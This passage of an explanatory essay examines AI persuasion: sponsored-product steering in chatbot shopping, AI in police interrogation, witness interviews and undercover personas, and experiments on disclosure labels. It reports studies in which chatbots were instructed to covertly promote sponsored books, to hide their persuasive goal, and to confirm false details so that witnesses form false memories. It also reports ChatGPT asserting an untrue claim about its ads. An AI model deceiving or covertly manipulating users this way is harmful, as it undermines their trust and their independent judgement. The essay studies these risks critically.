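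When instructed to be subtle, the model treated the books more evenly. The gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, the gap in personal appeals from 65 to 33, and the gap in caveats from 55 to 38. The extra length fell to 29 words. Together, the changes in tactics and wording statistically account for more than 90% of the lost persuasion. The uneven treatment seems to have both sold the books and revealed the promotion, since a reader who gets a glowing paragraph about one novel and a dull sentence about another has reason to be suspicious.

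The best predictors of a sponsored choice were the caveats and the flat descriptions, followed by personal appeals. Superlatives didn't predict anything, probably because nearly every conversation had them. A shopper on guard against hype would therefore be watching the wrong books. (The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so these are correlations. A reader who was already leaning towards the sponsored book may have prompted more of the same.)

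Even the subtle version sold about 50% more sponsored books than neutral placement did, and only 14.6% of its users noticed any bias. The seller's incentive is therefore different from the one in Luo's study, where disclosure cut sales by four-fifths. In this study, labelling the promotion reduced sponsored choices only a little, while concealing it reduced them by a third. A shop that cares only about today's sales might as well label its promotions and push hard. One that worries about customers feeling cheated later has more reason to choose the subtle version, which is harder for customers and regulators to detect.

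### When participants learned the truth

Before explaining the experiment, the researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of the chosen book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable differences between groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again.

The share who kept their book barely changed in the search group. It fell by 3.2 points in the group whose chatbot had only placed sponsored books first, and by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion groups, which is roughly one in eight of those who had kept their book after a persuasive chat. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, so they evidently learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

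Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced genuine conviction, because people stood by their choices as often as those nobody had tried to persuade. This conclusion seems too strong. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet more than 60% of every group preferred a dollar to the book they had picked. Most participants didn't much want their book, and steering people between things they don't much want can't be very hard. People using the chatbots enjoyed the task more than those using the search page, but were no more confident that their book suited them.

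The steering also did participants little harm, because the sponsored books came from the same search results as the others and suited them about as well on average. In a real shop, the sponsored product may be the one with the highest profit margin, and the customer pays for that margin. A real advertiser could also match products to customers, which the researchers think would strengthen the effect. On the other hand, the experiment asked people not to look anything up, whereas a person spending £900 on a mattress will probably read a review first.

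### Advertising in today's chatbots

Salvi and colleagues note that OpenAI once called advertising in chatbots a "last resort". The company began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published in October, reports totals of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. Google also runs ads in its AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Southern's *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (2026).

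OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the company's rules. Ads carry a label, appear separately from the answer and do not influence it. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, and never see conversations. The test covered adults on the free tier and the cheaper Go subscription, and excluded ads near subjects such as health, mental health and politics. Free users can opt out of ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

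If OpenAI keeps to these rules, its ads are much closer to the neutral placement in the e-book experiment than to the persuasion. But they are better targeted, because OpenAI selects them by the topic of the conversation and, unless the user switches this off, by past chats. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages. The advertiser doesn't learn that a user has asked about back pain and cheap flats, but those questions can still determine which ad the user sees.

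Users have to trust that advertising doesn't influence the chatbot's answers. A slight bias against the products of companies that don't advertise would be very hard to spot in a single conversation, and asking the chatbot doesn't help. In AdExchanger's *I asked ChatGPT where my ads were but it was wrong*, a reporter asked ChatGPT why no ads were appearing. It replied that ads ran only on mobile devices and produced a chart to support this, but OpenAI confirmed that the claim was untrue.

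In September OpenAI announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which goes further. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes how a person who clicks on an ad starts a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. The advertiser can give the agent custom instructions, a product list and forms for collecting customers' details, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format where the click opens a conversation* (2026).

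A labelled sales agent that a customer reaches by clicking on an ad is more honest than a secretly sponsored adviser, because she can expect a sales pitch. It is also close to the labelled version of the e-book experiment, in which 55.5% of people chose what the sponsor wanted. But she may have just been asking ChatGPT for impartial advice in a similar conversation. She can see from the label who is paying for the new agent, but not whether it has been instructed to answer her questions accurately or to criticise every product except the sponsor's.

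## Machines in interrogation and undercover policing

A police interrogator has to get a reluctant person talking, as a salesman does, and then bring them to a decision that may send them to prison. The interrogator also has to judge whether the answers are true.

Police have already used AI-generated faces to catch suspects online, and at least one company sells police departments chatbots that pose as people. Machines that question travellers at borders have reached the trial stage. Law review articles discuss machines that interrogate suspects in custody and interrogators who show suspects deepfaked evidence, but no well-known case involves either yet.

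### What an interrogator does

The Reid technique, a leading interrogation method in North America, begins with an interview in which the officer watches for signs of lying without accusing anyone. Over nine more steps, the officer makes the crime seem less blameworthy, for example by suggesting that anyone might have lashed out after a day like that. The officer may also lie about the evidence.

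In *Liar, Liar, Pants on Fire!*, a paper on the constitutional law of robot interrogators, Thomasen argued that a machine might do each part of this job well. She wrote the paper before today's language models existed.

An interrogator first builds rapport. People confided in ELIZA within minutes, and Thomasen cites research suggesting that an artificial character may seem less threatening than a person. People talked longer to a character that nodded and responded than to one that just stared.

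To make an avatar more persuasive, a designer can change its face, voice, clothes and size to suit the person being questioned. In early studies, people saw large male avatars as dominant and smiling female ones as inviting, so a single machine could play both the good cop and the bad cop.

The last task is judging truthfulness. People correctly judge whether someone is lying at most about 60% of the time, and training helps only slightly. A machine could measure pupils, voice and body stiffness, and use the readings to choose its next question.

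The claim about lie detection has held up worst, but the first two claims look stronger now than when she made them. People disclosed private information to the robot iCub, and language models have changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did. But confessing to a crime has far more serious consequences than agreeing with a stranger about tax policy, and none of those experiments tested anything like a confession.

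### The avatar at the border

Thomasen's main example was a kiosk that researchers, mostly at the University of Arizona, were developing with money from the US Department of Homeland Security. Its screen showed the upper body of a virtual officer, who asked travellers questions and might show them pictures of contraband. Cameras and a microphone recorded their reactions, and the software decided whether a human officer should question them further. The pictures were meant to catch people who kept quiet, since someone who recognises an object may look at it longer or have wider pupils.

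The researchers tried the system, called AVATAR, on travellers at Nogales in Arizona and at Bucharest airport, but no border agency is known to have adopted it for routine screening.

The European Union spent about €4.5 million on a similar project, iBorderCtrl, which ran from 2016 to 2019. Before their trip, travellers were to answer an animated border guard's questions by webcam while software scored their small facial movements for signs of deceit. In an early test on about 30 people, the software was right roughly three-quarters of the time. A reporter for The Intercept who tried it in 2019 answered truthfully, but it judged four of her sixteen answers false. The project ended without the EU putting the system into service. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents and won access to only some.

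An accuracy of 75% would be useless at a border, where nearly everyone is honest. If 10 travellers in 10,000 were lying about something serious, the machine would flag seven or eight of them along with about 2,500 honest people. Officers would have to question more than 300 travellers for each liar they found.

An avatar that can't detect lies might still be useful to police. Thomasen notes that courts in the United States and Canada have rejected polygraph results as unreliable, yet a failed polygraph test sometimes prompts a confession. The avatar could have the same effect on a suspect who thinks it works, and it would put pressure on innocent suspects as well as guilty ones.

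### Silence, self-incrimination and privacy

Thomasen thought a machine's questions would raise few new legal problems. In both countries, police must tell a suspect in custody about the right to silence, but may then apply psychological pressure short of coercion. In one Canadian case she cites, a man said eighteen times that he wanted to remain silent, and the Supreme Court of Canada still found the continued questioning lawful. A machine could give the warning itself, and she suggested that programmers could prevent it from making threats or promises. That was plausible for a scripted avatar, but a language model composes its own sentences, and a developer can't rule out an improper promise of leniency, only make it unlikely.

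The sensors worry Thomasen more. A suspect who distrusts the police can normally stay silent for protection. But if the machine shows a silent suspect a photograph of the weapon, a camera can record the suspect's pupils widening. Thomasen argues that this reaction has the same meaning as an admission, so by collecting it the state in effect forces the suspect to make one. Recording the reaction may also be a search, since the police are obtaining something the suspect can reasonably consider private. She compares the machine to a sniffer dog, and courts treat a dog's sniff as an act of the state.

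In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the US Supreme Court let police take blood from a drunk-driving suspect who had refused, because the right against self-incrimination covers testimony and blood isn't testimony. A prosecutor could object to Thomasen's view by arguing that pupils aren't testimony either. But the Court added that a lie detector test may be a way of obtaining testimony even though it measures the body, which favours Thomasen.

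Thomasen's argument about silence also assumes that the readings reveal what a person knows. If they don't, the machine hasn't extracted an admission, but the traveller has still given up her privacy and may come under suspicion for nothing. Either way, there is a case for Thomasen's recommendation to limit, by law and by design, what such machines may record.

### Does torture law assume a human interrogator?

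McAllister (2017), in *Stranger Than Science Fiction*, asks who would be responsible if the droid that questions Princess Leia in *Star Wars* were real. The United Nations Convention Against Torture defines torture as severe pain or suffering, physical or mental, that someone inflicts intentionally for a purpose such as getting information, with the involvement of a public official. McAllister thinks this definition fits human torturers but may not cover an autonomous robot that chooses how to question a prisoner. The designer didn't choose the method, the commander may not have known about it, and the robot isn't an official and may not be able to intend anything.

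Governments have looked for gaps in the convention before. McAllister recalls the American "torture memos", in which government lawyers read the prohibition so narrowly that it hardly restricted interrogators. She proposes an additional protocol that would expressly ban torture and other cruel treatment by autonomous devices.

The gap is probably smaller than McAllister suggests. The convention covers suffering that an official instigates, consents to or acquiesces in, so a commander who orders a machine to hurt prisoners has no defence. The doubtful case resembles that of the mattress retailer who gave Maya a sales target and never read her conversations. An officer might tell a system to get answers, the system might start telling a prisoner every night that his children were in danger, and the officer might say that nobody intended this. A duty to monitor the machine would deal with that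 excuse without requiring a theory of robot minds. McAllister was writing about a possible future and assumed for the sake of argument that fully autonomous systems would arrive.

### Machines that question witnesses

Police also interview witnesses, who usually have no reason to lie but whose memories are easy to distort. People rebuild a memory each time they recall an event, sometimes adding details from a leading question or another witness.

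In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could give witnesses false memories. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute recording of an armed robbery in a shop. After a short computer game, 150 of them answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", though the robbers had come on foot.

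Fifty people answered these questions in an online survey, fifty typed their answers to a chatbot that only went through the list, and fifty used a chatbot built on GPT-4 that also commented on each answer. The remaining fifty, the control group, skipped this stage. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire about what they remembered, and nearly all did so again a week later. The table gives the share of the five false details that people remembered as real.

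| How the researchers questioned people | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

(These are shares of answers, not of people, although the paper sometimes describes 36.4% as the share of users who were misled.)

The scripted chatbot did not reliably produce more false memories than the survey, so the chat format itself made little difference. The effect came from GPT-4's commentary, which the researchers had designed to mislead. They told GPT-4 to confirm the false details, often with some elaboration, and to tell participants who disagreed that their answers did not fit the evidence. When one participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match its records but that a tattoo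 was easy to miss. The participant later reported having seen one.

The study is evidence against using an interviewer that endorses false details, not against AI interviewing as a whole. It had no human interviewer for comparison, and a detective who endorsed false details would presumably distort memories too. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a social robot that gave people wrong information before a memory test influenced them about as much as a human did.

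The false memories from the generative chatbot lasted, and after a week people were still more confident in them than the control group was in its own false memories. But the control group's errors had nearly doubled by then, perhaps because the first questionnaire, though it looked neutral, had planted ideas by asking about things like the tattoo.

Nobody would deliberately give a police chatbot the instructions that Chan and colleagues gave theirs, but language models tend to agree with people anyway, because training on human approval rewards agreement. Milne and May, psychologists who study police interviewing, wrote in 2026 that their continuing research finds less accurate recall and more errors among people exposed to AI that validates and elaborates on their accounts. A chatbot that police intended only to be friendly could therefore reinforce witnesses' mistakes.

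#### Interviews with children

Children are harder to interview than adults, and the accepted advice is to ask them open questions such as "What happened then?" *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) reports two experiments with children who had witnessed a staged event. In the first, either a language model or a human supplied the opening rapport-building questions, and all the children then answered the same standard questions about the event. Children talked more, gave more detail and remembered the event more accurately after the model's opening questions than after the human's, though they liked both kinds of interviewer equally.

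The second experiment kept the opening the same and let the interviewers write the questions about the event. The model asked fewer questions than trained humans did, and fewer open ones. Each of its questions brought out more correct details, but also more errors about central parts of the event, which in a real abuse inquiry could include who did what. Having an avatar rather than a human ask the questions made no significant difference in either experiment.

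Earlier results were more favourable to the language model, apparently because the human interviewers were weaker. In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, 78 children aged six to eight watched a film that included behaviour someone might mistake for abuse. A researcher read ChatGPT's questions aloud to about half of them. ChatGPT followed the recommendations as often as the untrained humans did, and drew out less false information overall, mainly because it asked fewer questions. In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with professionals and students in ten-minute interviews with simulated children. The model asked an average of about 9 recommended questions, compared with about 19 in the human interviews.

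These results suggest that a model could help put a child at ease while a trained person asks the questions about the event. HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026), a notice from a European crime-prevention institute, draws a similar conclusion and calls for human oversight. How children respond to questions about a harmless film is also a poor guide to how they respond when they have to talk about a parent.

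#### What police want it for

In June 2026 the British government opened a centre to speed up the adoption of AI by the 43 police forces of England and Wales. Milne and May describe possible uses of AI in interviewing. Chatbots could take first accounts from large numbers of witnesses, software could prompt officers to ask open questions, and avatars could play witnesses for officers in training.

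They think all of this needs more research before police rely on it. Nobody yet knows how AI interviews affect traumatised witnesses or people with cognitive disabilities, or whether errors build up when one program interviews a witness, another transcribes the account and a third summarises it. Officers also tend to trust confidently worded, well-formatted output over their own judgement. A mistake might come to light only in court, after the interview has altered what the witness remembers.

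Human interviewers set a low standard, however. A 1992 study of more than 600 police interviews in England and Wales found that officers routinely assumed guilt and sought to confirm it, and an evaluation that Milne helped carry out in 2001 still found serious faults. Software that stopped a tired constable from asking leading questions could protect witnesses. Of the uses that Milne and May list, training seems the safest, because it involves no real witness whose memory could be harmed.

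### AI personas in undercover work

Police have used AI-generated faces undercover. *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, 2026) describes how an officer in Livonia, Michigan, opened a dating app account as "Caleb", with an AI-generated picture of a teenage boy. A man wrote to Caleb and said he was interested after the officer replied that Caleb was 15. They exchanged messages for days until the man drove to a meeting, where police arrested him. *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026) reports that officers in Connecticut have used software that makes them look like minors.

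These operations automate only the disguise. An officer still wrote Caleb's messages and could decide when to stop. The technique dates back to at least 2013, when the Dutch charity Terre des Hommes used a computer-generated girl called Sweetie to talk to men online. Using an artificial face also means police don't have to show a suspected abuser a photograph of a real child.

A product called Overwatch goes further by automating the conversation. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* revealed it through public records requests. Its maker, Massive Blue of New York, offered police "lifelike virtual agents" that would talk to suspects by text message and on social media. Departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. Its intended targets included suspected drug and human traffickers, as well as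 "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists.

Malwarebytes' *The AI chatbot cop squad is here* (2025) describes two of the company's example personas, Heidi, a lonely, divorced 36-year-old activist from San Francisco, and Jason, a shy bilingual teenager who likes anime and hiking. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* adds a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents came from Yemen and who writes in the right dialect of Arabic. It also reports that the software scans social media for possible suspects before a persona approaches anyone.

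The records contain much less about results. By the summer of 2024 the product had led to no known arrests. In Pinal County, Arizona, an elected supervisor asked the sheriff's chief deputy to explain the programme and was told that the details were "essentially trade secrets". Criminal Legal News reported that the sheriff's office had made no arrests with the product after six months, though the office was following a lead in an arson case. Koebler's request for the county's training materials and presentations, *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, is marked as rejected.

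Little has become public since. In August 2026, KUAR's *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (2026) introduced a broadcast about a company that offers such personas to departments across the United States. Cole wrote in October that border departments were using them on protesters and activists, but the arrests in the same article all involved AI-made pictures or video. There is good evidence that police bought chatbots to pose as people, but hardly any evidence that the chatbots have solved crimes or of what they have said to anyone.

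Using undercover software on protesters is harder to justify than using it on suspected traffickers, because trafficking is a crime and the First Amendment protects going to a demonstration. A student who hears that the sympathetic divorcee in her group chat may be police software might well stop discussing politics there, even if the software never reports her.

### May a machine tell the lies that an officer may tell?

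American courts allow undercover officers to lie about who they are, even to prisoners. In *Illinois v. Perkins* (1990), an informant had told police that Lloyd Perkins, jailed on another charge, had talked about committing a murder. Police put an undercover officer in his cellblock, posing as an escaped convict. The officer discussed a breakout and asked Perkins whether he had ever killed anyone. Perkins described the murder at length.

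The officer had not told Perkins of his right to silence, as police must before they interrogate someone in custody. The Supreme Court held that no warning was needed, because the rule "forbids coercion, not mere strategic deception". The warnings exist to counter the pressure of being alone with the police, and Perkins felt no such pressure because he thought he was chatting with another inmate.

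The reasoning depends on what the suspect believes, so it seems to cover machines. If Perkins had exchanged messages on a smuggled phone with software that posed as an escaped convict, he would have felt no more pressure than he did with the officer. However, once prosecutors have charged someone with a crime, undercover agents may not deliberately draw out statements about that crime without a lawyer present. A duty to disclose the machine would make undercover use impossible, so the EU's disclosure rule has an exception for law enforcement.

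Critics of police chatbots point out that the software can talk to thousands of people at once without a break. Defenders reply that this changes nothing in principle, because if one officer can lawfully pose as a convict, a hundred can too, and doing it more efficiently doesn't make it illegal.

Courts have often considered how much pressure or persuasion the police used. In *Ashcraft v. Tennessee* (1944), officers questioned a man about his wife's murder for 36 hours, working in relays because they needed rest, and the Supreme Court held that this was inherently coercive. A machine could question a suspect for that long without a break. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents spent more than two years writing to a Nebraska farmer, through invented organisations and a false pen friend, before he ordered child pornography. The Court overturned his conviction because the government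 hadn't shown that he was disposed to commit the crime before its agents first contacted him. A single chatbot could carry on this kind of correspondence with the population of a whole state.

When the Supreme Court restricted GPS tracking of cars in 2012, Justice Samuel Alito observed that in the past the greatest protections of privacy had been practical. Police rarely followed someone for a month because it took too many officers. Cost has limited undercover work in the same way. The Illinois police sent an officer into a jail because they had a specific reason to suspect Perkins, and few forces would assign an officer for a month to befriend a student who had merely attended a march. An automated persona costs almost nothing per conversation, so a department no longer needs much of a reason to use one.

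The reply therefore holds for a single conversation but not for a programme of them. If police may deceive a particular suspect through an officer, he seems to lose nothing more when software tells him the same lie. Permission to deceive people whom nobody suspects is a much larger power, and courts never had to rule on it while it was too expensive to use. A sensible rule would require police to have, for each target, the grounds that a careful force would want before committing an officer. The rule could be looser for personas that wait for others to write first, as Caleb's account did, than for personas that seek people out.

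An officer can also notice that the supposed trafficker is really a victim, or that a suspect has started to talk about suicide, and get help. A chatbot might miss these signs or make the situation worse, one of the dangers Criminal Legal News raises. Someone would have to read the conversations as they happened, which would reduce the savings.

Software could leave a better record than an officer's memory of a cellblock conversation. A court could read every message and the system prompt, and judge whether the persona had suggested the crime. Criminal Legal News doubts that police would keep such a complete record, and asks whether detectives could leave out messages or conceal that a lead came from an AI. A court could exclude evidence from any persona unless police had preserved its full conversations and instructions.

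### Fabricated evidence

A suspect in an interview room knows he is talking to the police, and officers who deceive him usually lie about the evidence. The US Supreme Court tolerated this in *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), where an officer falsely told a suspect that his cousin had confessed.

The law is less settled on evidence that police manufacture. *Truth and Technology* lists falsified forensic evidence and fabricated witness statements among the tactics that courts have permitted, whereas Thomasen states that investigators may not create false evidence. Courts have ruled both ways. In *State v. Cayward* (1989), a Florida appeals court threw out a confession that police had obtained with fake laboratory reports, partly because a forged document might stay in the file and later be mistaken for a real one.

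Generative AI makes far more convincing forgeries possible. Farber and Vyas (2025), in *Truth and Technology*, imagine detectives showing a suspect a deepfaked video of an accomplice who confesses and names him. Logan (2026), in *Deepfakes in Interrogations*, calls police use of deepfakes for this purpose "inevitable". Both articles discuss what police may do rather than what they are already doing.

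False evidence can lead innocent people to confess. In a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel, a researcher accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key, which none of them had done. Among those who had been working at a slow pace, 35% signed a confession when there was no witness, and 89% did when someone claimed to have seen them press it. Robert Nash and Kimberley Wade later found that people who saw a doctored video of themselves taking money were more likely to come to believe they had taken it than people who were only told that such a video existed. Healy (2025), in *Designed Deceit*, also discusses whether a deepfake can change a suspect's memory as well as his decision. A murder suspect would resist confessing more than students accused of a trivial offence, but he would also face much more pressure.

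Farber and Vyas propose that courts treat any confession obtained with AI-fabricated evidence as involuntary, which would keep it out of the trial. Courts normally decide whether a confession was voluntary by weighing all the circumstances, and police can't easily predict the outcome. Under a flat rule, police would know in advance that a confession obtained with a deepfake would be inadmissible.

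It seems odd, though, to exclude a confession because software made the video but admit one because police hired an actor. The suspect reacts to the evidence without knowing how it was made. A rule against all fabricated exhibits would be more consistent, and courts would not have to decide whether a retouched photograph counts as AI. Officers could still lie aloud, as in *Frazier*. That distinction between exhibits and spoken lies is hard to defend if the only concern is false confessions, since a spoken lie was enough to get false confessions from students in Kassin and Kiechel's experiment. It makes more sense if courts also want to keep forgeries out of police files.

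Farber and Vyas also expect software to read a suspect's face, voice and posture during the interview and suggest tactics to the detective. Neither rule would cover this use, which need not involve fabricating anything. The suspect would see a human being across the table and have no way of knowing that a machine had picked the question.

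## What disclosure does and does not change

The mattress retailer can tell customers that Maya is a machine by putting a label on the chat window, repeating the notice every hour, or having Maya say so when someone asks. It could disclose her purpose, which is to sell the house brand, in the same ways. Regulators have mostly asked for a label, and mostly one that discloses identity rather than purpose.

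### An AI label and a statement of purpose

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment that compared the two kinds of disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom rated a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The chatbot ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its instructions, the fact-based ones that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, told it not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

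About a third of the participants saw no label. Another third saw a card saying that they would be talking to an AI chatbot, with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. The rest saw a version of the card that also stated the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, listed the kinds of evidence it would use, and said that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal. The chatbot had no information about which card a person had seen, so it couldn't adapt.

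| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy | Disagreed outright in the chat | Said afterwards it was a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points | 7.1% | 98% |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 7.5% | 99% |
| AI label, goal and instructions | 6.3 points | 15.5% | 99% |

The statement of purpose halved the chatbot's effect, while the AI label left it where it was.

A study that finds no difference may easily have missed a small one, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat the two groups as practically equivalent if the label changed persuasion by less than 3.7 points in either direction. The data ruled out a change of 3.7 points or more. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from about −2 to +2. The label may therefore have removed as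 much as a sixth of the chatbot's influence, but probably not more.

### Persuasion knowledge

The researchers explain the results with persuasion knowledge, marketing scholars' term for people's understanding of how others try to influence them. Someone who recognises a sales pitch can discount it, look for the catch, or argue back. On this account, a disclosure helps when it reveals an intention that people hadn't already recognised.

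The AI label gave people little new information, because nearly everyone in the unlabelled group realised they were talking to a chatbot, and 29.5% of them remembered seeing a label that wasn't there. By contrast, people who saw the statement of purpose were more aware that the chatbot had tried to persuade them, looked harder for flaws in its arguments, and rated it as colder and more manipulative, though they were no angrier. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties.

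This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Participants answered the questions about persuasion after giving their final opinion of the policy, so the order of cause and effect is uncertain. Also, people who have read that a chatbot has instructions to change their minds will naturally agree later that it tried to.

The card also combined several pieces of information, and much of its effect may have come from revealing the order to hide the goal. Learning that someone has been told to keep something from you is itself a reason to distrust them. A deployer that stated its purpose openly would have no such order to reveal, and might lose less than half of its influence.

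Other features of the experiment make it hard to say how large the effect would be elsewhere. Everyone learned that the conversation was campaign outreach, so even the unlabelled group had some idea of its purpose. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. Participants had to stay for two rounds of messages, whereas members of the public might close the window after reading such a card. But people who saw one every day might stop reading it. Deployers could also lie on the card, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such statements to be binding and open to audit.

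Halving a chatbot's influence isn't necessarily good for the user. The experiment measured how far opinions moved, not whether people got better at telling sound claims from unsound ones. A health ministry's chatbot that gave accurate facts about a vaccine would presumably lose influence too if it disclosed its purpose, so it might persuade fewer people of something true. Its users would still have a right to know that purpose.

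### When people may think a human is speaking

If the AI label failed only because everyone already knew the source was an AI, it should work better on people who don't know. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with written messages instead of conversations. In 2024, the researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated argument about a policy, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model wrote it, told others that a human policy expert did, and gave the rest no author.

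Only 31% of the people who saw no author thought an AI had written the message, while 39% thought a human had. Among those who saw the AI label, 95% believed it. So the label told many readers something they hadn't assumed, yet opinions moved almost exactly as far with it as without it. The difference was 0.11 points, with a confidence interval of about two points either way. (Calling the model an "expert" may have helped it, and older readers did respond worse to the AI label than to the human one.)

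Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found much the same in conversation. GPT-4o argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The researchers told some people they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". In the "expert" group, 45% later described their partner in a way that showed they thought it was human, and 21% suspected an AI. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and about 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups.

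But the partner's stated identity did matter in a similar experiment on a more personal subject. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited people with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue with them about a conspiracy theory they believed. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, adding delays and spelling mistakes to make the human identities convincing. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points when people thought they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a human.

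Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to feel less judged by a machine. Instead, participants found the AI less neutral than the supposed human and more of a threat to their freedom to decide. Perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of the gap. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those people may also have been harder to persuade.

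Other health research suggests the same. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. Across topics, the difference seems to disappear. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis of 121 experiments, by Huang and Wang, in which AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour. AI was less effective only at changing people's intentions.

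Labeling AI-generated images does make people less inclined to believe what the images imply, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments on social media posts reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*. This is probably because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, whereas learning who wrote an argument about college athletes doesn't change how good the argument is.

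### Why a label can still ruin a sales call

These results seem to conflict with the sales experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which purchases fell by about four-fifths when the bot disclosed at the start that it was a machine. Part of the explanation is that customers expect a person when they pick up the phone, so the disclosure gave them new information, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants were typing to something that behaved exactly like a chatbot.

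That can't be the whole answer, because the label also told many of Gallegos and colleagues' readers something new and they didn't care. The customer has more reason to care, because he can judge an argument about tax policy on its content, but when he buys a financial product he relies partly on the seller's competence and good faith. Luo's customers thought the disclosed bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Ballot's participants may have cared for a similar reason, since the subject was their own health.

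Customers can also leave, whereas most of the persuasion experiments paid people to sit through the argument, so the label had little chance to affect whether they listened. The truck drivers in Xu and colleagues' study could ignore the call, and fewer of them responded when the agent said it was an AI. Disclosure did not reliably change how many would take the load, perhaps because that decision depended on the route and the pay.

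A label therefore seems to matter most when people would otherwise assume the speaker is human and they care who is speaking, either because they have to trust the speaker or because they are deciding whether to give up their time. This is an inference from studies that differ in many other ways, and an experiment that varied both conditions could overturn it.

Every shopper in the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues knew that the assistant was a chatbot, so on this explanation an identity label would have changed nothing. The shoppers did not know the chatbot's purpose. But most people still chose a sponsored book when they were given a warning and "Sponsored" labels. Even the largest fall compatible with the data would have removed little more than a third of the chatbot's effect, compared with the half that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card removed.

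The notices probably led people to suspect different things. A "Sponsored" tag is attached to a book, and the shopper has to work out that the enthusiastic paragraph about it is part of the advertisement. The card in the policy experiment described the speaker and quoted its instructions. The shoppers also had less reason to resist, since a sponsored novel may be enjoyable. For Maya, this suggests that a notice such as "This assistant has instructions to recommend our own mattresses" would be more effective than a small tag beside the product.

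Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* cites earlier research in which labelling only some false news stories as false made the unlabelled ones more believable. Similarly, if every honest company's voice agent announced itself on the phone, people might take the lack of an announcement as a sign that the caller was human, which would help scammers.

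### Do reminders help people who use companions?

There is little direct evidence on whether repeated reminders help or hurt users of companion chatbots. The banner in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was in effect a continuous reminder, and it didn't make people feel noticeably less warm towards the chatbot. But they had known it for only a few minutes and it was talking about public policy, so this is weak evidence of how reminders would affect someone who has confided in a companion for a year.

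Reminders could help people who lose track of the fact that they are talking to an AI, and children who never quite understood it. *RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 356 reports of people who had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. Seven concerned companions or AI therapy, where users know at first that they are talking to software but may become less certain as the relationship develops.

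People who already know they are talking to a machine learn nothing new from disclosure, which is why Luria doubted that mandatory reminders would help. People also stop noticing warnings they see often.

Reminders may also do harm. Boissin and colleagues cite research by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which AI helped people feel heard, but an AI label reduced the benefit. De Freitas and colleagues found that feeling heard was the main reason companions relieved loneliness. An hourly notice might therefore take away some of the comfort without weakening the attachment, when the reverse would be better. Telling a user who is alone at midnight, yet again, that nobody is there could be unkind as well as useless.

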